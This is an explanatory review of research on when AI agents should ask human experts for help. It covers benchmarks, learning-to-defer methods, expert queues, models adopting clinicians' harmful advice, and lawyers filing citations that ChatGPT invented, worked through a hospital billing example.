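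- a stronger model, o4-mini, with no extra information
- GPT-4o itself, with a plan that a person had written for solving the task

The agents completed 30.3% of tasks alone, 42.6% with the stronger adviser and 51.9% with the better-informed one. Information therefore helped more than extra reasoning ability, which supports consulting someone who knows something the agent does not. However, the informed adviser had a plan for solving each task, and few real experts are so well prepared. The adviser also gave away the answer in about 6% of tasks, despite instructions not to.

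With the informed adviser, the agent asked for help during the work in only 10% of tasks, so these questions could explain at most 10 of the 21.6 points gained. The adviser also commented on plans before the work began and gave the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none. The experiment therefore measures the value of having a knowledgeable partner throughout a task more than that of letting an agent ask when it is stuck.

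### When the user is the tool

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a different arrangement, in which the agent runs the task and asks its user for specific contributions. Their scheme describes what a person can offer under three headings.

| Heading | What it includes | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Judgment, creativity and action in the outside world | Telephoning the insurer about a disputed claim |
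| Information | Specialist knowledge, private facts and preferences | Explaining the rounding arrangement |
| Authority | Responsibility for decisions and permission to act or share data | Deciding whether to reissue old invoices |

*The scheme from Human Tool, with hospital examples added.*

Before the study, each participant filled in a questionnaire under these headings, and the agent received the answers as a profile. It then divided the task into smaller and smaller parts and decided whether it or the person should handle each part. In a hospital, profiles like these could help an agent send the rounding question to a clerk and the invoice question to the manager. But the profiles contain only what people think to mention, and a clerk might not think of a telephone call from years ago.

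Under the scheme, the agent should also explain the goal at the start, ask questions and offer guidance during the work, correct misunderstandings, and confirm the result at the end. The guidelines recommend casual language and encouragement, and advise against repetition.

The experiment had 32 participants. Half planned trips and half wrote story outlines. Everyone did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with an agent that could call on them in this way and one with an ordinary chatbot that had the same software tools. Both systems used GPT-4o, and half the participants used the agent first.

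Software checked the travel itineraries against requirements such as the budget, valid flight numbers and lodging rules. Average accuracy was 86.7% when the agent called on the user and 72.7% with the ordinary chatbot. For the stories, the average score given by a language model rose from 58.6 to 68.4 out of 100. Twenty people also compared the outlines in pairs, preferring the new system's in 61% of comparisons and the chatbot's in 37%. Participants reported about 20% less mental effort when writing stories, but the reduction for travel planning was not statistically significant.

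The same person, with the same knowledge, took part in both conditions of this experiment, so the gain came from how the system worked with that person. The Minecraft study, by contrast, measured the value of adding an expert. Good questions were only part of the difference, since participants also credited how the agent broke down the task and guided them through it. The experiment did not test these features separately. The paper reports mainly the statistically significant results from a long series of questionnaires, which may make the improvement look more consistent than it was.

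The results are better evidence about consulting people on preferences and creative work than about filling gaps in factual knowledge. In travel planning, the agent mostly asked about preferences and trade-offs, such as cost against comfort, while the flight and hotel details were already in its database. In story writing, it asked for ideas, criticism and judgments of taste. The scheme's "information" heading includes specialist knowledge, but neither task required the participant to know a rare fact about the world.

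### Questions that only an expert can follow

How well a question works also depends on who reads it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), language models wrote requests for help on behalf of robots, and people tried to solve the problems from the requests. Experts succeeded more often than novices on every type of task, by 11 to 21 percentage points. When a robot had to retrieve an object, experts succeeded in 63% of attempts and novices in 41%. Requests written by people also left out some of what less-informed helpers needed.

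A brief question may therefore be enough for one colleague but not another. An experienced clerk might recognise the rounding problem from the words "always a dollar out", while someone new to the billing desk, or an expert hired through a marketplace, would need a sample claim, the two totals and an account of what the agent had already tried. The extra detail takes longer to read, so an agent should ideally adapt the question to the reader.

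People also differ in how they want to be asked. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI with several tasks running at once, and five wanted it to ask more questions when instructions were vague. Two preferred to get several questions together instead of one at a time. Grouping questions would suit a busy clerk, but the Minecraft results show the risk of waiting too long to ask.

### Feedback from professional freelancers

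Two trials involved experts with professional experience of the work. In both, the researchers decided when the experts would contribute, so neither trial shows whether an agent can consult an expert at the right moment.

In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at Upwork, tested agents on 322 simple, fixed-price jobs from the site. Experienced freelancers wrote a list of requirements for each job, checked the agents' results against it, and explained what was wrong. Agents that had failed then tried again with this feedback.

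| Model | Success at first attempt | Overall success after feedback | Retried jobs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

*Results from Yi and colleagues.*

On 91 engineering and architecture jobs, the gain was large for two models. GPT-5's success rate rose from 30% to 51% and Gemini's from 33% to 56%, while Claude's rose only from 56% to 60%.

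Some of the failed jobs might have succeeded on a second attempt without feedback. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, so the improvement cannot be credited to the freelancers alone. The reviewers also told the agents which requirements they had missed, then graded the next attempt against the same requirements. An agent could therefore improve after being told that a spreadsheet lacked a column, which a careful reviewer could notice without much rare knowledge. The agents also had no web search, so some of the feedback may have supplied facts they could otherwise have looked up.

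Yi and colleagues weigh the cost of feedback against its benefit, much as an agent would when deciding whether to ask. Feedback is worthwhile if a successful job is worth more than the extra cost of feedback divided by the increase in the success rate. Feedback raised GPT-5's success rate by about 14 percentage points, so if checking the work and giving feedback added $14 to the cost of each job, it would pay for itself on jobs worth more than $100. This calculation leaves out any harm from a failed job that nobody notices. A wrong insurance claim, for example, may cost more than the lost value of a correct one, which would make feedback worthwhile on smaller jobs too.

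### Engineers' advice and clearer instructions

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, tested much newer models on eight projects that building engineers had already completed, such as modelling a heat pump and predicting when rooms would be occupied. They gave six Claude and GPT models three versions of each project:

1. the engineer's original request
2. a clearer request, which a language model had developed by questioning the engineer
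3. the clearer request plus the engineer's advice on how to do the work, such as recommended methods, common mistakes and sample code

On the seven projects with a separate original request, the clearer request raised the success rate from 5% to 76%. Then adding the engineers' advice lowered the rate from 79% to 68% across all eight projects. In paired comparisons, the advice raised the score 40 times, lowered it 59 times and left it unchanged 43 times.

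Most of the improvement from the clearer request had little to do with expertise. A language model reviewed the 120 failed runs on original requests and attributed 101 of them to unclear requirements. In one project, nine runs by Claude models retrieved the right weather data but failed because nobody had told them to include columns for the coordinates. These results are strong evidence for clarifying instructions, but they provide almost no evidence about gaps in a model's knowledge.

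The clearer requests came from a consultation in which a model asked real specialists 361 questions. About 30% of the questions concerned how the work would be scored, 14% the use of data and 12% the output format. The process took a median of 16 rounds and 65 minutes of the engineer's time per project. That would be a long time for one question, but it is modest compared with the 8 to 160 hours the engineers had spent on the projects.

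Two projects illustrate how the advice did harm. For the heat pump, 15 of the 18 runs with the engineer's method followed it step by step and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven other runs examined the errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer's method had missed, and scored at least 99.5. In another project, the advice led agents towards more complicated models, and the number of successful runs fell from 12 to 6 out of 18. That project accounts for six of the 15 additional failures, so the average effect depends heavily on a few projects.

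The study is weak evidence against consulting experts about missing facts. The researchers accepted only projects that already included enough information to complete the work, so the agents weren't missing a fact like the rounding arrangement. The advice was also optional, and the agents received it whether or not they needed it. A clerk's tips on writing billing software might likewise hinder a capable agent, even though the agent could not do without the same clerk's one-sentence explanation of the rounding rule.

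## When the expert is wrong, busy or no better informed than the model

Most tests of whether agents ask for help provide a helper who is always right and usually free. Real experts make mistakes, get tired and have other work to do. The strongest models also outscore experts on some very hard written tests, so an agent that asks and accepts whatever the expert says can do worse than one that never asks.

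### When the model knows more than the expert

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* uses 198 of the most challenging ones. It reports 65% accuracy for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from outside the field, even with web access. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%. At least eleven models scored above 93% on Vals AI's version of the test, *GPQA Diamond* (2026).

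The true gap is probably smaller. The 65% appears to come from the full GPQA collection, and its creators chose the 198 questions partly because experts could answer them. Still, specialists clearly have long-tail knowledge gaps too. A chemist who has worked on polymers for 20 years may remember little about enzymes.

This changes the calculation in the earlier example, where using the wrong rounding rule cost $500, asking the billing desk cost $40, and the clerks were right 90% of the time. If the clerks are right only 65% of the time and the agent 60%, asking reduces the expected loss from errors by (0.65 − 0.6) × $500 = $25, which is less than the $40 it costs. The agent should now ask only if its own chance of being right is below 0.65 − 0.08 = 0.57. If the agent asks three clerks who make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 72% of the time, which reduces the expected loss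 by $59 but costs $120.

On a question where the model is 96% likely to be right and the expert 65%, asking the expert and following the expert's answer raises the expected loss from $20 to $215.

The case for consulting an expert depends, however, on the gap between the expert's knowledge and the model's on the particular question. Exam scores weaken the case for consulting people about published science, but they are almost irrelevant to unwritten facts such as the rounding arrangement. With unwritten facts, the danger is that the clerk misremembers a call from years ago.

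In medicine, models are also catching up with or overtaking many of the people they might consult. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations with clinicians about consultations, writing and research, and grades the answers against requirements that physicians wrote. Becker's Physician Leadership reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, but it also made the test hard for models by taking about a third of the examples from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses.

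A knowledgeable doctor can still score low on such a list. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that doctors spread tests over several visits and ration those that are unlikely to help, while a model loses nothing by listing every test in the textbook. In its study of nine primary care physicians, reading a model's suggestions raised the doctors' adherence to recommended practice to 70%. They did not accept every suggestion, and one rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a second test had confirmed the diagnosis.

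In a larger study, *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 100 cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice, much as an agent would consult a human expert. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated thousands of possible actions by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. Then 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked.

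Access to AI improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. When they used the model, they averaged fewer than two exchanges with it and often left out its good suggestions. Had they included those suggestions, the combined plans would have beaten both the physician and the model, because each contributed something the other had missed.

The physicians in this experiment were in the position of someone who would consult a specialist. The people who set the standard were mostly specialists, so the result doesn't show that models outperform the specialist whom an agent would consult. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. A specialist reviewing a plan could notice and add a missing test, although Wu and colleagues also found that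 having several models work together improved the results.

### What joint work adds

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together in many other settings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each human–AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, so a g of −0.5 means the team did half a standard deviation worse.

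| Experiments | Team against the better of the two (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

*Results from Vaccaro and colleagues.*

Teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But on average they did worse than the better partner did alone, and the gap was largest when that partner was the AI.

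In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

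This finding may not count against consultation, even though the agents most worth using are increasingly the stronger party. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person heard the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, whereas a consulting agent hears a person's advice and then decides. If the suggested explanation is right, a strong agent should be a good judge of a clerk's advice, just as the bird experts were good judges of the AI's. The experiments cannot confirm this, because so few of them gave the AI the final decision.

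Selective asking also differs from working together on everything. Suppose an agent answers 95% of ordinary billing questions correctly but only 10% of those about unwritten arrangements, which make up a tenth of the total. The clerk answers 70% of the ordinary questions and 90% of the others correctly. The agent is right 86.5% of the time overall and the clerk 72%, so following the clerk on everything would reduce accuracy. Following the clerk only on unwritten arrangements would raise it to 94.5%.

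The whole gain depends on the agent recognising the questions in that tenth, and agents are still poor at this when their records look complete. There is also little direct evidence about assigning separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments did this, and their average result was positive (0.22) but far from statistically significant.

Tang and colleagues designed the Human Tool system partly in response to the meta-analysis. They argue that teams may do badly when the AI is stronger than the people because people still organise and check the work. But their main comparison didn't include the agent working alone, so the study cannot show that the team beat its stronger member.

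Team members may also need time to learn about each other. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had a single session, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers had conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. The average effect was 0.12 in conditions with this feedback and −0.17 in those without.

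The difference is tentative, and no study had varied feedback alone. It was clearer where the AI explained its answers. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner (−0.31), while those given both tended to do better (0.30, with an interval that includes zero). Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if people can learn whether to believe it. The same may hold for an agent that receives a clerk's reasons. If the hospital records which answers later led to correct payments, the agent can learn whose advice to trust on which questions.

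### Choosing whom to ask and what to tell them

Learning to defer turns such records into a rule. The system described by Mozannar and Sontag loses one point for each wrong answer, whether the error is its own or the expert's. To lose as few points as possible, it should hand over a case when

P(expert is right) ≥ P(the system's best answer is right).

This is the earlier rule for asking with the cost of asking set to zero. The system cannot observe either probability, so it learns them from past cases to which both the correct answer and the expert's answer are known. The network has one output for each possible answer and one more for handing over, and it divides a total score of 1 among them. Training minimises, over all the cases,

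−log(score of the correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(score of handing over).

Suppose that, on a group of similar X-rays, the system's best answer is right 70% of the time and the radiologist is right 80% of the time. The penalty is smallest when the best answer gets a score of 0.7/1.8, or about 0.39, and handing over gets 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. Handing over scores higher, so the radiologist gets these X-rays. If the radiologist were right only 60% of the time, the best answer would score 0.44 and handing over 0.38, so the system would answer.

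Standard versions of this method treat an expert's accuracy as fixed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In a public collection of image labels, Mou and colleagues also found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points in the second half of their session.

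Their remedy lets the probability that the expert is right change over time. One version learns a separate handover score for each position in a working session, such as the 30th image. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case, including whether the expert's last checked answer was right. When the expert starts to make more mistakes, the system hands over fewer cases.

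The first test used small photographs of ten kinds of object and simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The recurrent version raised the whole system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC (the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one) rose from 0.792 to 0.836.

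Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Removing all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the result on the photographs by at most 0.36 points, but feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern. The X-ray result probably overstates what a hospital would gain, because Mou and colleagues simulated the radiologist and deliberately exaggerated the drift. The system also gets feedback only on the cases it hands over. If it stops asking a tired clerk, it can't detect that the clerk has recovered, so it should sometimes ask just to check.

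A clerk's knowledge can also be out of date when the clerk isn't tired. If an insurer changed its rounding rule last week, looking for patterns over a working day would not reveal the change. A record of every mistake a clerk makes could be used to monitor staff, which would be unlikely to make them more willing to share what they know.

An agent also has to decide what to show the person it asks. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of expert and the choice of extra information as one problem. For each expert, the system finds the source of information that minimises expected error plus the source's price, with no extra information as an option. It then adds each expert's fee and picks the combination with the lowest total.

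Suppose the billing agent can pay $40 to ask an experienced clerk or $15 to ask a new one, and can prepare a worked sample of a disputed claim for $10. A mistake still costs $500.

| Whom the agent asks | Chance of a right answer | Expected loss from errors | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced clerk, question only | 90% | $50 | $40 | $90 |
| Experienced clerk with sample claim | 91% | $45 | $50 | $95 |
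| New clerk, question only | 70% | $150 | $15 | $165 |
| New clerk with sample claim | 90% | $50 | $25 | $75 |

*Invented figures for the hospital example.*

If the agent first chose a clerk based on the bare question, it would pick the experienced one and pay $90. Sending the new clerk the question with a sample claim would cost only $75. This fits the robot study described earlier, in which people who knew less needed more detailed requests.

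A plausible training method, which multiplies a score for the choice of expert by a score for the choice of information, can get this choice wrong. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which one expert has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The first expert without extra information is the lowest-cost choice. However, one common form of the method gives the experts costs of 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40, so the system picks the second. The first expert's combined cost is higher because it includes the 0.90 for extra information that the best choice would not use.

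Their own method avoids this by learning how often each combination fails when a chosen reference expert succeeds and when that expert fails. Suppose the reference expert fails on 20% of cases. If a combination fails on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of the cases the expert gets wrong, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. When the method could train on every source, it had the lowest average loss on two sets of test data at every price of information.

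The training data are the main obstacle to using this method with people. Each expert has to answer every training example first unaided and then with the extra information. A clerk would remember the question the second time, whereas software can be run again with no memory of it. A hospital would also have few past cases of any one unwritten arrangement, so it could learn who is generally reliable about insurers but not who remembers a particular call.

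### When too many questions reach one person

Even an excellent expert is of limited use when fifty questions are waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers a stream of questions and gives each answer a confidence level, based for example on how many repeated attempts agree. The system can accept the answer or send the question to a queue for experts. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it accepts, each question it sends to the queue, and each period a question waits.

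Let h be the model's accuracy at a given confidence level, L the cost of an error, and M the full cost of sending one more question when b are already waiting. The best policy sends the question when

h < 1 − M(b)/L.

M includes the expert's fee and the extra delay that the question causes. If nobody sends anything else, each waiting question costs w per period, and the expert finishes one question per period with probability μ, then clearing a queue of b questions costs

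w × b(b + 1) / (2μ).

With w at $5 and μ at one half, a single question costs $10 in waiting. Clearing five questions costs $150 and clearing six costs $210, so the sixth adds $60. With the $40 fee included, M is $50 for an idle clerk and $100 for a clerk with five questions waiting. If an error costs $500, an agent should ask the idle clerk whenever its chance of being right is below 90%, but the busy clerk only when it is below 80%. This simplified calculation ignores questions that arrive later, which the full model includes.

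The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it learns only from the questions it sends to an expert. If the first few results overstate the model's accuracy, the system stops sending similar questions and never corrects the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence so far. It consults experts often at first and less as evidence accumulates, while still accounting for the queue.

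They prove that learning adds a total cost that grows, in the worst case, roughly with √(KT), where K is the number of confidence levels and T is the number of questions. Quadrupling the number of questions then doubles the extra cost, so the extra cost per question halves. In tests on mathematical and medical questions with Qwen models, taking the queue into account was essential when experts could not keep up, but made no difference when they could answer every question before the next one arrived.

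Agents can also compete for one person's time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that have stopped. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer could be in the project's records. Searching them takes time but leaves the person free to answer something else.

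The model described earlier also covers several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it loses nothing by waiting for the answer.

If every agent has stopped and only the person can help, the person should first answer the question where delay would do the most harm. This order is not always best when agents have alternatives. The agent with the most urgent task may still have an hour of other work, or a good chance of finding the answer itself, so a less urgent question can come first. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal.

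Their policy calculates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Suppose two stopped agents lose $10 and $30 per period. If each has its own person, both finish after one period and lose $40 in total. If they share a person who first answers the question from the agent losing $30, they lose $40 in the first period and $10 in the second, so sharing costs an extra $10. The policy uses such amounts to estimate the cost of each possible next step.

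On 864 synthetic groups of three or four tasks, this policy's costs were on average within 0.07% of the best possible and 18–31% lower than under three standard rules for when to ask. In a smaller test with language-model agents handling purchases, it also had the lowest average cost in every setting. The policy needs estimates of how likely each search is to succeed, which a real office may not have.

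Some companies already have to manage limits on their staff's time. Wang and colleagues report that if the restaurant-booking company OpenTable is short-staffed, it can adjust when its AI customer-service agents pass cases to people. They also report that Anthropic's employees have built tools to sort competing requests from their AI agents.

The queue model and the model of shared attention both assume that people always answer correctly, but overworked people may become less accurate. If a clerk's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% by the afternoon, the agent's threshold for asking in the original example falls from 82% to 72%, even before the agent accounts for the queue. Agents that ask about everything could therefore lower the quality of the answers they most need.

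### Agents that adopt wrong advice

An agent that consults a fallible person needs to use good advice and resist bad advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models in 21 versions that differed mainly in how much reasoning each could do. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own. It then saw the case again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis.

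Expert notes that included the right diagnosis among several raised the share of models' diagnosis lists containing it by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models copied it from the notes. Misleading notes, which left out the right diagnosis, lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro with a high level of reasoning.

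On these averages, passing on a clinician's notes improves the lists if more than about 21% of the clinicians are experts and the rest are misleading (0.21 × 20.4 ≈ 0.79 × 5.4). This threshold takes only diagnoses into account. The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, which doctors had graded by how much harm each could do, and many models repeated them.

| Model | Mild harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Death |
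|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

*Share of the clinician's harmful next steps that each model repeated, from Lopez and colleagues.*

Gemini 3 Pro would apparently have recommended most of the harmful steps without the notes, since reading them hardly raised its overlap with those steps. These models are also at least a generation old, and the newer ones in the study were generally less influenced by the notes.

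Lopez and colleagues tested two inexpensive safeguards. The first runs the model 20 times and keeps only recommendations that appear in more than half the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. The second tells the model that the clinician is unsure. In three models, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones. An agent should therefore ask a clerk how certain the answer is, and its software should keep "I think so" in the reply instead of shortening it to "yes".

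Repeated runs help when the model has enough medical knowledge to sometimes reject an expert's answer. They would do little for the rounding arrangement, because a model that has no information about it would probably accept the clerk's answer all 20 times. The agent needs outside evidence, such as the hospital's paid claims. Working out an unknown rule from years of payments is hard, but once the clerk has proposed one, the agent can compare it with what the insurer paid on a few dozen claims. A clerk who is right only 65% of the time can still be useful, because the agent can catch a wrong answer before it leads to a batch of wrong bills.

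### Experts who pass on a model's inventions

Experts can also trust a model too much. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of similar cases from many countries. It can include only inventions that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how often lawyers file invented material or how often they catch it before filing.

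The lawyers were trained to check the citations and had access to the decisions, but they relied on the model instead. An expert whom an agent consults could do the same. Wu and colleagues report that 66% of American physicians use language models, and a hired programmer with several questions waiting has good reason to paste one into a chatbot. The agent may then pay for a second opinion and receive another model's guess, or even its own, presented as a person's judgment.

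This risk is greatest for published facts, where a chatbot's answer sounds plausible and an expert may not look it up. Asking for the source helps, because the agent can then check the manual or court decision itself. For an unwritten arrangement, the agent can ask how the clerk knows. "I took the call" is a better reason to change the billing code than "that's how insurers usually do it", which the model could have guessed on its own.
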